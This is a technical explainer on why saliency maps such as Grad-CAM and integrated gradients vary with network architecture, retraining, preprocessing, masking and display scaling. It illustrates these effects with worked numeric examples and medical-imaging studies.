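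VGG networks instead take the maximum of each 2 × 2 block, so only the largest value in each block receives a gradient. Rao and colleagues found that this step also produces a checkerboard-like pattern in VGG-19's gradient maps.

Grad-CAM maps are ordinarily computed at the last convolutional layer. In a ResNet, no downsampling follows that layer, so the map doesn't have this problem. At earlier layers, Grad-CAM averages the gradients within each channel, which removes the pattern and all other variation in the gradients across positions. HiResCAM and gradient times input keep the pattern because they don't average the gradients.

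Herdt and colleagues tried to remove the checkerboard pattern by replacing every strided convolution except the first. Each replacement was a pair of ordinary convolutions with bilinear downsampling between them, trained to reproduce the original output. ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%, and the maps became smoother. With DeepLift maps from hidden layers, the insertion area improved by an average of 2.14%, but the deletion area worsened by 11.8%. The researchers suggest that the stride gives some pixels more influence than others in the original network. If so, part of the checkerboard accurately describes that network, and smoothing it away makes the map easier to read but somewhat less faithful.

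They also found that DeepLift maps from hidden layers could beat Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, the best hidden-layer results were an insertion area of 0.706 and a deletion area of 0.044, compared with 0.684 and 0.147 for Grad-CAM. The comparison favours DeepLift because the researchers picked its best result from many layers and allowed a different layer for each measure. The best insertion result came from a fairly deep layer and the best deletion result from an early one, so the tests don't show which layer is best to use.

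Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values and centres them on zero, also affects some maps. Rao and colleagues found that blurring gradient-times-input maps more widely made them much better at locating the right photograph on VGG-19, but not on ResNet-18. To find out why, they tested a version of VGG-19 with batch normalisation, and the improvement disappeared. They argue that centring the values on zero makes the sign of each pixel's contribution almost random, so positive and negative scores no longer gather in separate areas. This comparison is unusually informative because it changes only one component of the architecture. Blurring improved integrated gradients maps on both VGG-19 and ResNet-18, so the effect also depends on the saliency method.

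### Vision transformers

ViT-B/16's Grad-CAM maps differ from VGG-16's because of how a transformer carries information to the class score. Coarseness can't explain the difference, since both networks have a 14 × 14 grid.

Many vision transformers add a class token, an extra token that belongs to no patch. The attention layers pass information from the patches to this token, and after the last block (an attention layer followed by a small network applied to each token) the classifier head reads the class token alone. Changing a patch token at that point cannot change the score, so its gradient is exactly zero:

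$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_i^{\text{final}}}=0\ \text{ for every patch } i$$

In a transformer that classifies from a class token, the final patch tokens don't affect the output, so their gradients are zero. Grad-CAM applied to them gives a blank map, however strongly the network relied on the image. Users therefore have to take the patch tokens from an earlier point, usually the input to the last block, where they can still influence the class token. In a transformer that averages the patch tokens instead, the final patch tokens do have gradients.

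Moving to an earlier point exposes Grad-CAM's averaging problem again. Suppose the class token gives patch *i* an attention weight $a_i$. If we hold the attention weights fixed and treat the later steps as linear, the patch contributes $a_i\,(u\cdot x_i)$ to the score, where $x_i$ is its token and $u$ is a list of channel weights that is the same for every patch. The gradient in channel *k* is then $a_i u_k$. Grad-CAM averages it over the patches, so its value for patch *i* is

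$$\bar a\,(u\cdot x_i)$$

where $\bar a$ is the average attention weight. The patch's own attention weight has vanished from the formula. If $u\cdot x_i$ is 5 for one patch and 4 for another, and their attention weights are 0.1 and 0.9, they contribute 0.5 and 3.6 to the score. Grad-CAM gives them 2.5 and 2.0, and marks the wrong one as more important. Multiplying each token by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does, gives the correct values here.

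Real transformers use several sets of attention weights in parallel, and changing a token also changes the attention weights. The simplified formula therefore shows how Grad-CAM can go wrong on a transformer, but not how often. Poolpol and colleagues found that Grad-CAM did better than HiResCAM in deletion tests on a breast MRI transformer, so the lost attention weights are not always the larger source of error.

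Attention also weakens the link between a token and its place in the image, because a token can take in information from all 196 patches in the first block. If each block kept 80% of a token's content and filled the rest with a mixture from other patches, a token entering the twelfth block would have only about 9% (0.8¹¹) of its original content. A bright token over the sky may therefore reflect evidence from the boat below. Actual networks mix their tokens by different amounts, and a saliency map of the last block doesn't show how much.

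Some large vision transformers also develop a few tokens with values many times larger than the others. These high-norm tokens tend to lie over plain background, and the networks seem to use them to store information about the whole image. Because Grad-CAM multiplies its weights by the tokens' values, a single high-norm token can dominate the map. In a photo of a boat, for example, if a token in the sky scores 8 and the patches on the boat score 0.8, rescaling the map to a maximum of 1 leaves the boat at 0.1 and puts a bright dot in the sky. Even if the network did use that token, the dot wrongly suggests that it relied on that patch of sky. Most transformers normalise every token before the attention step, and computing the map from the normalised tokens removes most of the difference in size.

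### Identical outputs, different maps

Because of these effects, two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have different Grad-CAM maps. In a simple example, the image is a single row of four pixels. Network P has one filter, which copies each pixel into the cell at the same position. Network Q also has one filter, but it fills each cell with the pixel to the left, and the first cell takes the last pixel. Both networks then average their four cells to get the class score.

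| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the pixel | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | |
| Feature map of P | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Feature map of Q | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM for P | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | |
| Grad-CAM for Q | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | |
| Fall in either score when the pixel turns black | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | |

The order of the cells doesn't affect their average, so the two networks give the same output for every image. Every cell has a gradient of 1/4. Yet Grad-CAM's map for Q is brightest at the second pixel, which is already black and contributes nothing.

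A saliency method is implementation invariant if it gives the same map for any two networks that produce the same output for every input. Grad-CAM lacks this property because its maps also depend on the feature maps inside the network. Input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion have it when applied to pixels, but layer-wise relevance propagation does not. Rao and colleagues show that rewriting a network in an equivalent form can even give high relevance to pixels that have no influence on the score.

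Both maps in the table are correct as descriptions of the cells, because the second cell of Q does supply 1.5 of the score. One could therefore defend Grad-CAM as a description of a network's inner workings, which differ between P and Q. But people make a mistake when they lay the cells over the image and read them as pixels. Most people who look at a heatmap want to know which part of the picture mattered, and for that question implementation invariance is a reasonable requirement.

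Two trained networks never match this example exactly, but it rules out the common inference that different maps mean different evidence. If ResNet-50's map highlights the hull of a boat and VGG-16's highlights the water beside it, the maps alone don't establish that the networks use different evidence. One could test this by covering the hull, then the water, and measuring how far each network's score falls.

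### How the head is trained

Two networks with the same convolutional layers can produce different maps if their classifier heads were trained differently. The type of head matters most. In *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification*, Dalena, Scagni and colleagues (2026) used a head that connects every cell separately. Positive and negative gradients cancelled so completely that Grad-CAM gave a usable map in only 1 of 30 cases, while HiResCAM gave one in all 30.

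*How to Probe* (2025) tests how saliency maps change with the loss function, the formula that training minimises, when a linear head is trained on top of an already trained network. Cross-entropy compares the classes with one another after softmax, while binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. On 2 × 2 grids of photographs, heads trained with binary cross-entropy gave maps that stayed within the correct photograph much better. This held for every saliency method and network in the study, including both ordinary networks and B-cos networks, which are designed to be easier to explain. Networks trained with labels and networks trained without them gave similar-looking maps when their heads used the same loss.

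A likely reason that binary cross-entropy gives better localisation is that softmax cross-entropy doesn't penalise an equal increase in every class score. If a patch of fur causes such an increase, it appears in the map for every class. Binary cross-entropy penalises the increase for wrong classes such as "sofa". Both maps may be faithful to their own class scores, so better localisation is not evidence of greater faithfulness. A comparison of two architectures should use the same loss for both, because otherwise some of the difference in the maps may come from how the last layer was trained.

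### Retrained copies as a yardstick

Training is partly random, because the software sets some starting weights at random and shuffles the images. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found that input gradients fluctuated considerably between networks that differed only in this randomness. Grad-CAM, DeepLift, SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad were noisy to different degrees, but with each, two training runs could attribute a prediction to qualitatively different features. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* similarly reports that, for chest X-rays, the overlap between the maps and regions marked by experts varied substantially over five runs with different random starting weights.

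A difference between one ResNet and one VGG network might therefore be no larger than the difference between two copies of the same ResNet. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, made both comparisons. They trained Inception v3 twice and DenseNet-121 once on two public collections of chest X-rays, one with 10,675 images for detecting pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and one with 14,863 images for pneumonia. They then measured the structural similarity (SSIM) of the maps, where 1 means identical. These are the methods for which they give both figures:

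| Method and disease | Two copies of Inception v3 | Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI, pneumothorax | 0.643 | 0.487 |
| XRAI, pneumonia | 0.836 | 0.754 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumonia | 0.270 | 0.184 |

XRAI sums integrated gradients over regions of the image. In all three rows, most of the drop in similarity from 1 already appeared between the two copies, and changing the architecture added a smaller drop. For Grad-CAM, Arun and colleagues report only whether the similarity exceeded 0.5. For pneumonia, it did in both comparisons, and the maps were significantly more alike between the copies than between the two architectures. For pneumothorax, it fell below 0.5 in both, and Grad-CAM is not on their list of methods whose maps agreed better between copies than between architectures. So for pneumothorax, they found no clear effect of architecture on Grad-CAM beyond that of retraining.

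The researchers replaced only the final layer of each network, so both should have kept their pooled heads, which makes Grad-CAM's averaging an unlikely cause of the differences. The networks may have used different evidence, or their cells may have drawn on different pixels. The study also compared just one pair of copies, so we can't tell from it how much two retrained networks typically differ.

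Arun and colleagues treat similar maps from different copies of a network as desirable, and XRAI did best by that standard. But XRAI also failed their randomisation test on both diseases. A method that ignored the network would give identical maps for any two copies, so high repeatability is desirable only if a method's maps depend on what the network has learned.

Sigut and colleagues provide a better baseline by training five copies each of VGG-19, ResNet-50, Inception v3 and Xception to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in 739 photographs of the back of the eye. For each map, they kept the pixels with at least 75% of the maximum saliency and calculated what share fell in the background and in each of six sectors of the optic disc. They then measured the rank correlation between networks across 148 test images, using seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM.

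Among copies of VGG-19 or Inception v3, the median correlations were generally between 0 and 0.25. They were higher among copies of ResNet-50 and of Xception, with some above 0.5. Between different architectures trained on the same photographs, the average was only about 0.125, which is within the range of about −0.25 to 0.25 found between a trained network and an untrained one.

The effect of architecture may be even larger than these figures suggest. Copies of one architecture agreed better than different architectures did, even though the copies were trained on different selections of the training images, with three-quarters in common, while each comparison between architectures used models trained on the same selection. The heads probably also affected the size of the correlations, since the researchers replaced the pooled heads with ones that connect each cell separately, which removed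 Grad-CAM's guarantee even on ResNet-50.

Sigut and colleagues don't conclude that the saliency methods were at fault. If several areas of an eye contain enough information to detect glaucoma, a network and its copy may learn to use different areas, and faithful maps would then differ. This explanation is plausible and could also apply to Arun and colleagues' X-rays, because a chest tube can indicate a pneumothorax as reliably as the lung itself. Neither study covered the highlighted areas to test whether each network relied more on its own area than on the other's.

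Differences between architectures are hard to interpret unless each network is trained more than once. *A Study on the Interpretability of Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnostic Models* compares VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and an EfficientNet on photographs of the retina. When the researchers removed pixels in order of saliency, the output fell steadily for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 with most saliency methods, but fluctuated for the EfficientNet, whose maps were also more scattered. The paper suggests that the EfficientNet's compact design may be responsible, but the fluctuations could also come from that particular training run, or from how the network reacts to missing pixels regardless of which saliency map is used.

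### Five architectures on lung scans

*Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026) compared Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, ResNet-101, DenseNet-161, EfficientNet-B0 and ViT-B/16. The networks learned to classify lung CT slices as normal, benign or malignant, using a public collection of 1,190 slices from 110 patients. Their accuracy ranged from 83% for EfficientNet-B0 to 89% for ViT-B/16.

According to the abstract, Grad-CAM highlights tumours effectively in most of the convolutional networks but is much less faithful on the transformer, because attention is not local. The results section describes nearly the opposite: the transformer's maps pinpoint malignant areas, the two ResNets' maps are diffuse, and DenseNet-161's mark the edge of the image.

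Neither account is based on a measurement. Panboonyuen gives formulas for the overlap with tumour outlines and for the fall in confidence after masking the highlighted area, but reports no values. Panboonyuen judged localisation by looking at the maps of ten test slices, five of them malignant. The paper defines Grad-CAM for "a chosen convolutional layer" and doesn't specify which tokens it used in the transformer, although that choice can determine whether the map is blank.

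Panboonyuen suspects that DenseNet-161 learned a shortcut from the edges of the scans. Covering the edges and rerunning the network would have tested this directly. The paper also proposes a consistency score, the average IoU between a reference map and the maps of networks retrained from different random starts. This score would have provided a standard for comparing the five architectures, but the paper reports no values for it.

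## Why do saliency maps change with image preprocessing?

Two saliency maps from the same architecture can also differ because software prepared the image differently. Preprocessing is everything that happens between the image file and the network's first layer, such as resizing, cropping, enhancing the contrast and rescaling the pixel values. Sometimes the network cancels a preprocessing change exactly, so all its later calculations stay the same. Any change in the map is then an error in the saliency method. If a trained network only gives the same answer for the altered image, a change in the map may be correct, because the network may have used different evidence. A network retrained on differently prepared images is a new network and may have learned to rely on something else.

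### A shift that the network cancels

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, studied exact cancellation by adding a constant *m* to the input. A unit in the first layer multiplies the pixels *x* by its weights *w* and adds a bias *b*. To cancel the shift, they gave each unit a new bias, equal to the old one minus the weights times the shift:

$$b'=b-w^\top m$$

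The unit then has the same value as before:

$$w^\top(x+m)+b'=w^\top x+w^\top m+b-w^\top m=w^\top x+b$$

Everything after the first layer receives the same numbers, so the class scores are the same. The gradients with respect to the pixels are also the same, because they depend only on the weights and on which units are active.

"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" compares two networks that classify the handwritten digits of MNIST. The first, with three layers of 1,024 units, took pixels coded from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The second had the same weights but took pixels coded from −1 to 0, with its first-layer biases adjusted to offset the change. Both had an accuracy of 98.3%. Input gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input did not.

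A network with two input pixels and no hidden layers shows why saliency maps change with preprocessing. Its score is 2 × stroke + 3 × background + bias, where the bias is 0 in the old encoding and 5 in the new one.

| Pixel | Gradient | Old value | Gradient × old value | New value | Gradient × new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke (white) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Background (black) | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −3 |

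The score is 2 in both encodings, but the old map marks only the stroke and the new one only the background. Kindermans and colleagues count this as a failure, and it is one if the map is read as a description of the network alone. But both maps are correct relative to different reference images. The white stroke adds 2 to the score compared with an all-black image, and the black background subtracts 3 compared with an all-white one. Gradient times input uses whichever colour the encoding represents as zero for the reference image, usually without the reader knowing.

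A change of scale has the opposite effect. If all pixel values double and the first-layer weights halve to compensate, the gradients also halve, but gradient times input stays the same. Rescaling the gradient map for display then hides the change in the gradients.

### Reference points in integrated gradients

Integrated gradients compares the image with a reference image that the user picks, and only pixels that differ from the reference can get a nonzero score. Kindermans and colleagues found that a black reference gave the same map in both encodings, because they defined black as the lowest pixel value in the data, which was 0 in the first encoding and −1 in the second. A reference of zeros gave different maps because zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second.

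The black reference failed when the shift varied from pixel to pixel. The researchers added a checkerboard pattern to every image and adjusted the biases to cancel it. The black reference sets every pixel to the same lowest value, so it contains no checkerboard. The pattern therefore remained in the difference between image and reference and appeared in the map.

They could even choose what the map would show. For gradient times input, a desired map *s* requires a shift of

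$$m=\frac{s}{\partial f/\partial x}-x$$

because multiplying the gradient by *x* + *m* then gives *s*. With *s* set to a hand-drawn cat, and the shift limited to ±0.3 so that the digit stayed visible, a cat appeared in the explanation of a digit. It also appeared with integrated gradients, for both the black and the zero reference.

The simplest remedy is to add the same shift to the reference image, which leaves the difference between image and reference, and the gradients between them, unchanged. This makes the saliency map consistent but doesn't guarantee that it is useful. Boggust and colleagues point out that dark pixels in an X-ray can indicate a fracture. With a black reference, those pixels match the reference, so integrated gradients scores them as unimportant no matter how much the network relied on them.

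### Grad-CAM and the edge of the image

Kindermans and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but their derivation shows that its map would not change if the first layer cancelled the shift. Grad-CAM uses only a layer's feature maps and the gradients of the class score with respect to them, and both would stay the same.

Zero padding breaks the cancellation. Most convolutional networks surround the image with zeros so that a filter can be centred on the outermost pixels. The shift changes the pixels but not the zeros, while the new bias corrects for the filter's full width. At the edge, the first layer's output is therefore wrong by

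$$-\sum_{\text{outside}} w\,m$$

where the sum covers the filter weights that lie outside the image. For example, a filter with weights 1, 2 and 1 and no bias gives 0 everywhere on a black image coded as 0. If black becomes −1, the new bias is 4. Inside the image the output is −4 + 4 = 0, as before, but at the edge only two of the weights fall on pixels, and the output is −3 + 4 = 1. In the new encoding zero means white, so the padding acts as a white frame around the picture. Padding with −1 instead restores the exact cancellation. Without that correction, the difference can spread inwards through later layers and alter both the class score and the Grad-CAM map. The change in the map is then partly genuine, because the network's calculations have changed.

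In practice, people more often use the wrong preprocessing with nothing to cancel its effect. Many networks require the ImageNet normalisation, which *Deep Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Infrared-Thermography-Based CMT-Status Classification* applies to thermal images of cows' udders. The eye-disease classifier in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* takes values from 0 to 1 without this normalisation, with the colour channels in the order blue, green, red. If someone normalised its images out of habit, the classifier would receive values from about −2.1 to 2.6, and the saliency map would explain its response to a kind of input it was never trained on.

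### When the image changes but the answer doesn't

If a network gives the same score to a photo of a boat and its mirror image, we expect the second saliency map to mirror the first. If a change in brightness doesn't affect the score, the map should stay the same. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, call the first property equivariance and the second invariance. To measure equivariance, they transform the image, compute its map, and use cosine similarity to compare that map with the original image's map after the same transformation. A similarity of 1 means that the two maps have the same pattern.

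They proved that gradient and perturbation methods have this property if the network is exactly invariant and two other conditions hold. The transformation must only rearrange pixels, as a flip does, and any reference image must be unchanged by it. A plain black reference meets the second condition, but random noise does not. Gradient SHAP failed because it uses random references when it was tested on pictures of clothing, shifted so that pixels leaving one side re-entered on the other. Its map of a T-shirt changed although the network gave exactly the same probability.

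Real networks are rarely exactly invariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the pooling in their network with a head that connects each cell separately, and trained it on randomly shifted images. Shifts then barely affected its predictions, but its saliency maps no longer reliably shifted with the image. Similar outputs don't guarantee similar gradients. For example, if a unit computes ReLU(*x* − 0.5) and compression raises pixel *x* from 0.49 to 0.51, the output rises only from 0 to 0.01, but the gradient jumps from 0 to 1.

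Many such jumps could explain why *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes fine-grained saliency maps as very sensitive to slight colour changes, scanner noise and differences in tissue staining. Grad-CAM's averaging should dampen these jumps but can't remove them. The gradient map is correct both before and after the compression, because the slope did change. It is a mistake, though, to read the slope at one point as the pixel's importance for the whole prediction.

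One could average the saliency maps of an image and its mirrored copy, after mirroring the second map back. Mirroring the image then mirrors the averaged map exactly, but averaging can hide a disagreement between the two maps. If the network uses the bow of the boat in one picture and the stern in the other, the averaged map marks both.

Shifting, resizing and cropping also affect Grad-CAM through its grid. The cells in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer are 32 pixels apart, so shifting the image by 32 pixels moves the pattern by one cell, except near the border. A 16-pixel shift would move it by half a cell, which the grid can't represent exactly. Doubling the image's width and height gives four times as many cells, but it also makes the object twice as wide and tall while the filters stay the same size, so different filters may respond.

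Cropping changes how much of the body each image patch covers. *Quantifying the Resolution Ceiling of Prototype-Based Few-Shot Segmentation on Sub-Centimetre Pulmonary Nodules* calculates this for a network that divides a 224-pixel image into 14-pixel patches. A patch is 21.9 mm wide in a CT slice of the whole chest, 17.5 mm after cropping to the lungs, and 2.0 mm after cropping to a 32 mm tile. The paper is about outlining nodules, but the same limit applies to any saliency map with one score per patch. In the uncropped slice, a highlighted patch is over four times as wide as a 5 mm nodule, so it includes surrounding tissue even if the network used only the nodule.

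### Stability and responsiveness

A program that always returns the same blob would be perfectly stable under changes of brightness, and useless. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, therefore combine two measures. Consistency is the average structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps before and after a transformation, using only the cases where the predicted class stays the same. For flips, shifts and rotations, they undo the movement before comparing. Sensitivity is the average of 1 − SSIM over the cases where the predicted class changes, either because the image changed or because they replaced the network with an earlier version saved during training. COSE is the harmonic mean of the two:

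$$\text{COSE}=\frac{2\times\text{consistency}\times\text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency}+\text{sensitivity}}$$

A map that never changes has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0. A method that produces new random noise for every image has a consistency near 0 and a sensitivity near 1, so its COSE is also near 0. A method that scores 0.9 on one measure and 0.4 on the other has a COSE of 0.55, lower than the 0.65 of a method that scores 0.65 on both.

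Daroya and colleagues tested seven saliency methods on five image collections, using two convolutional architectures and two transformers. They had trained the networks on images with the same kinds of transformations used in the test. Grad-CAM had the highest average COSE, 64.7%, and came first in 65% of the settings. Integrated gradients averaged 61.3% and Grad-CAM++ 54.6%. Grad-CAM also had the highest average consistency.

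Grad-CAM did badly on the bird photographs of CUB-200, where its COSE with ResNet-50 was 44.0%, against 60.1% for integrated gradients. Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's large highlights hide the small differences between species. That is likely, but COSE may also be unfair here. If a network changes its answer from one species of gull to another because of the colour of the beak, a faithful map should mark the beak both times, but COSE counts the lack of change as a fault.

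A high COSE isn't evidence of faithfulness either. Suppose a program stores one random pattern for each class and displays the pattern for the predicted class. Under changes of brightness or contrast, the displayed pattern would change exactly when the prediction did, but it would contain no information about where the evidence was. For the same reason, the higher average COSE of all seven methods on the transformers than on the convolutional networks shows only a better balance between stability and change. It doesn't establish Daroya and colleagues' conclusion that transformers have better explanations.

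### Retraining on cropped or masked images

Researchers often crop or mask medical images to stop a network from using irrelevant surroundings. In *Mask of truth* (2024), networks trained and tested on chest X-rays with the lungs blacked out still detected fluid around the lungs with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance. *A Hybrid Approach for Brain-Tumor Detection and Classification from MRI Images* compared 28 model variants on raw scans and on scans with the skull and background removed. The removal lowered average accuracy from 99.1% to 98.0% on the original test set, but raised it from 89.5% to 93.8% on a second test set. This suggests that the skull or background held cues that worked only in the original collection.

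Masking a chest X-ray so that only the lungs remain visible tends to move the saliency map onto the lungs, even if the network has learned nothing useful about them. The network can hardly use what the mask has blacked out, and a uniformly black area activates few filters that detect edges or texture. Saliency maps are therefore weaker evidence that masking is necessary than they look. Swaraj, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?*, concluded that it is necessary after finding Grad-CAM highlights outside the lungs on unmasked X-rays of COVID-19 patients. They suspected the network was using a shortcut, which is plausible because wires and pacemakers appear in some of these X-rays. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) also reports that Grad-CAM's focus on the lungs became more pronounced when only the lungs and heart remained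 in the picture.

Masking can also remove evidence that a good diagnosis needs. Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification*, trained ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on original X-rays, on images masked closely around the lungs, and on images masked with a wider margin. The close mask consistently made the networks worse at detecting abnormalities. The wider mask partly reversed this loss, probably because it kept the area where blood vessels and airways enter the lungs. ResNet-50 detected abnormalities best overall with the original images, but recognised normal cases better with the wider mask. A highlight just outside the lungs may therefore reflect useful diagnostic evidence rather than a shortcut or an error of the saliency method.

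Cropping sometimes makes little difference. *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer* found that a model trained on images cropped to the lesion performed only marginally worse on uncropped ones. Saliency maps of a few uncropped images did not highlight the text or measuring marks.

### How removing the skull changed what a network learned

The best-controlled study of this question is Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*. They used 990 brain scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people, matched by age and sex. They prepared each scan in eight ways, with or without the skull, and either in greyscale or converted to black and white at one of three brightness thresholds. For each preparation, they trained the same small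 network 30 times, using ten data splits and three sets of starting weights.

The saliency maps were made with layer-wise relevance propagation and compared with those from the network trained on grey scans without the skull.

| Image | Accuracy with skull | Accuracy without skull | Map correlation with skull | Map correlation without skull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shades of grey | 71.1% | 81.6% | 0.13 | 1 (reference) |
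| Black and white, threshold 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Black and white, threshold 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Black and white, threshold 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% | 0.23 | 0.51 |

At the lowest threshold, nearly all the brain tissue becomes white, so a scan without the skull shows little more than the brain's outline. The network still reached 78.1% on these scans, compared with 62.5% when the skull was left in. Removing the skull had created a clear outline, and that outline alone was almost enough for the diagnosis. The maps fit this explanation, since their relevance lay mostly along the edge of the tissue.

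Retraining alone could make two maps differ, but it probably doesn't explain the low correlations in the column for scans with the skull. Networks trained on scans without the skull were also trained separately on altered images, yet their maps correlated at 0.51 to 0.58 with the reference. Some of the difference must come from the saliency method. The version of layer-wise relevance propagation used here assigns relevance in proportion to a pixel's value times its weight, so it gives none to areas that the software has set to zero.

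Tinauer and colleagues call the brain's outline a shortcut. That is a little harsh, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and brain shape is a recognised sign of the disease. Still, the network's accuracy doesn't prove that it detects changes within the tissue, because that accuracy could come from the outline.

### Contrast, intensity windows and augmentation

CT scanners record a much wider range of densities than a screen can show, so software selects a range, called a window, and sets everything below it to black and everything above it to white. For a window with centre *C* and width *W*, a density *h* becomes

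$$v=\min\Big(1,\max\Big(0,\frac{h-(C-W/2)}{W}\Big)\Big)$$

A common CT window for soft tissue runs from −160 to 240 on the standard scale, where water is 0 and air is −1,000. Healthy lung at about −850 and a hazy patch of diseased lung at about −600 both fall below this window, so they get the same input value. A network trained with this window can't use the difference between them, but one trained with a lung window can, so faithful saliency maps of the two networks should differ. *Interpretable Auto Window Setting for Deep-Learning-Based CT Analysis* (2025) describes a method that learns the windows during training. The learned ranges differed between two large datasets, but for both datasets they included a narrow window at high densities that brought out bone.

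Contrast enhancement can likewise change what a network learns. In *Automated detection of polymicrogyria in pediatric patients using deep learning*, a study of a malformation of the brain's folds, accuracy rose from 81.7% to 97.0% after the researchers added local contrast enhancement and a filter that smooths noise but keeps edges. They did not compare saliency maps, but with a gain that large, the network probably used different details. Enhancement may also strengthen a shortcut. Swaraj and colleagues chose ordinary equalisation of the whole image over a local method called CLAHE because CLAHE made bones and wires much more visible.

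Augmentation adds cropped, blurred, recoloured or otherwise altered copies of images to the training set. Dorneles, Garcia and Carbonera (2025), in *An approach based on class activation maps*, measured how seven kinds of augmentation changed the Grad-CAM maps of EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-10. They trained one network without augmentation and three with each kind, all from the same starting weights. On the 10,000 test images, the median correlation with the unaugmented network's maps was below 0.5 for every kind, and many maps were negatively correlated. The maps also overlapped less in their top 5% of pixels than in their top 20%. Yet the predictions stayed fairly similar, and every kind of augmentation improved accuracy.

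The differences may come partly from retraining, rather than from augmentation changing what the networks relied on. Dorneles and colleagues attribute them to augmentation alone because the starting weights were the same. But identical starting weights don't make training repeatable if the images differ, and the augmented networks also processed twice as many images. The seven kinds of augmentation gave very similar results, as we would expect if much of the difference came from retraining itself. A second unaugmented network, trained from the same weights with its images in another order, would have shown how much of the difference retraining caused.

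*Mitigating Pretraining-Induced Attention Asymmetry in 2D+ Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation* (2025) gives stronger evidence that preparation changed the network itself. It studies networks that receive neighbouring grey slices in place of the red, green and blue channels. Networks first trained on ImageNet's colour photographs treated these channels unequally, even after further training on microscope images. On a measure of this inequality, they scored 22.2 with occlusion maps and 183.0 with Grad-CAM++, while networks first trained on microscope images scored 10.3 and 70.1. Scores from different methods aren't comparable, but each method ranked the networks in the same order. Because occlusion measures the output directly, this agreement makes it unlikely that the difference is just an artefact of Grad-CAM++.

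Some methods use the saliency map during training. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* rewards a network when its class activation map resembles a mask of the lungs, and reports better classification and maps centred on the lungs. The better classification is a real result, but the maps need a separate test of faithfulness because the network was rewarded for producing them. The same applies to the maps from Gong and colleagues, who also rewarded a model for its saliency.

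### What the display adds

Software can change a map's appearance after the saliency method has finished. It usually scales each map to its own maximum, which is especially misleading when comparing maps from before and after preprocessing. Suppose a wire, a lesion and the heart have Grad-CAM values of 10, 4 and 2, and cropping removes the wire without affecting the other values. The lesion's scaled value rises from 0.4 to 1, and the heart's from 0.2 to 0.5.

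| Region | Value | Displayed before cropping | Displayed after cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire | 10 | 1.0 | (removed) |
| Lesion | 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Heart | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If the software hides everything below 0.5, the first picture shows only the wire, and the second shows the lesion in red and the heart faintly. The lesion's value never changed, but the pictures make it look as if cropping had turned the network's attention to the lesion. Using one fixed scale for both pictures prevents this mistake.

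Thresholds affect measurements as well as how a saliency map looks. Ozer, Guler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* that cutting a map at a threshold can produce a misleading outline. They prefer the pointing game because it uses the position of the map's peak, which doesn't depend on scaling or on a threshold.

Negative scores need care when a map is prepared for display. *Beyond Occlusion* (2025), a paper on prostate cancer, notes that HiResCAM's maps, unlike those of Grad-CAM++, include regions that lowered the score for cancer. Applying a ReLU to the map removes those regions. Min-max scaling keeps them but moves zero. If the values run from −4 to 6 and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a region with no influence gets 0.4, which many colour scales show as a noticeable green or yellow. A colour scale with a neutral colour at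 zero and different colours for positive and negative values avoids this.

*Explainable AI for chest radiographs* scales each map to the range from 0 to 1 and then averages the maps of networks trained from different random starts. The average is steadier than a single map, but the scaling gives a network with hardly any evidence for pneumonia as much weight as one with a great deal. If half the networks used the left lung and half used the right, the average would mark both lungs, although no single network used both.

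*Active and Inactive Tuberculosis Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks with MLP-Mixer* multiplies the Grad-CAM map by a mask of the lungs, hides the low values and overlays the rest on the X-ray in rainbow colours. The paper calls the signals outside the lungs irrelevant. They are irrelevant to tuberculosis, but if the network had relied on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray, the mask would have hidden the evidence.
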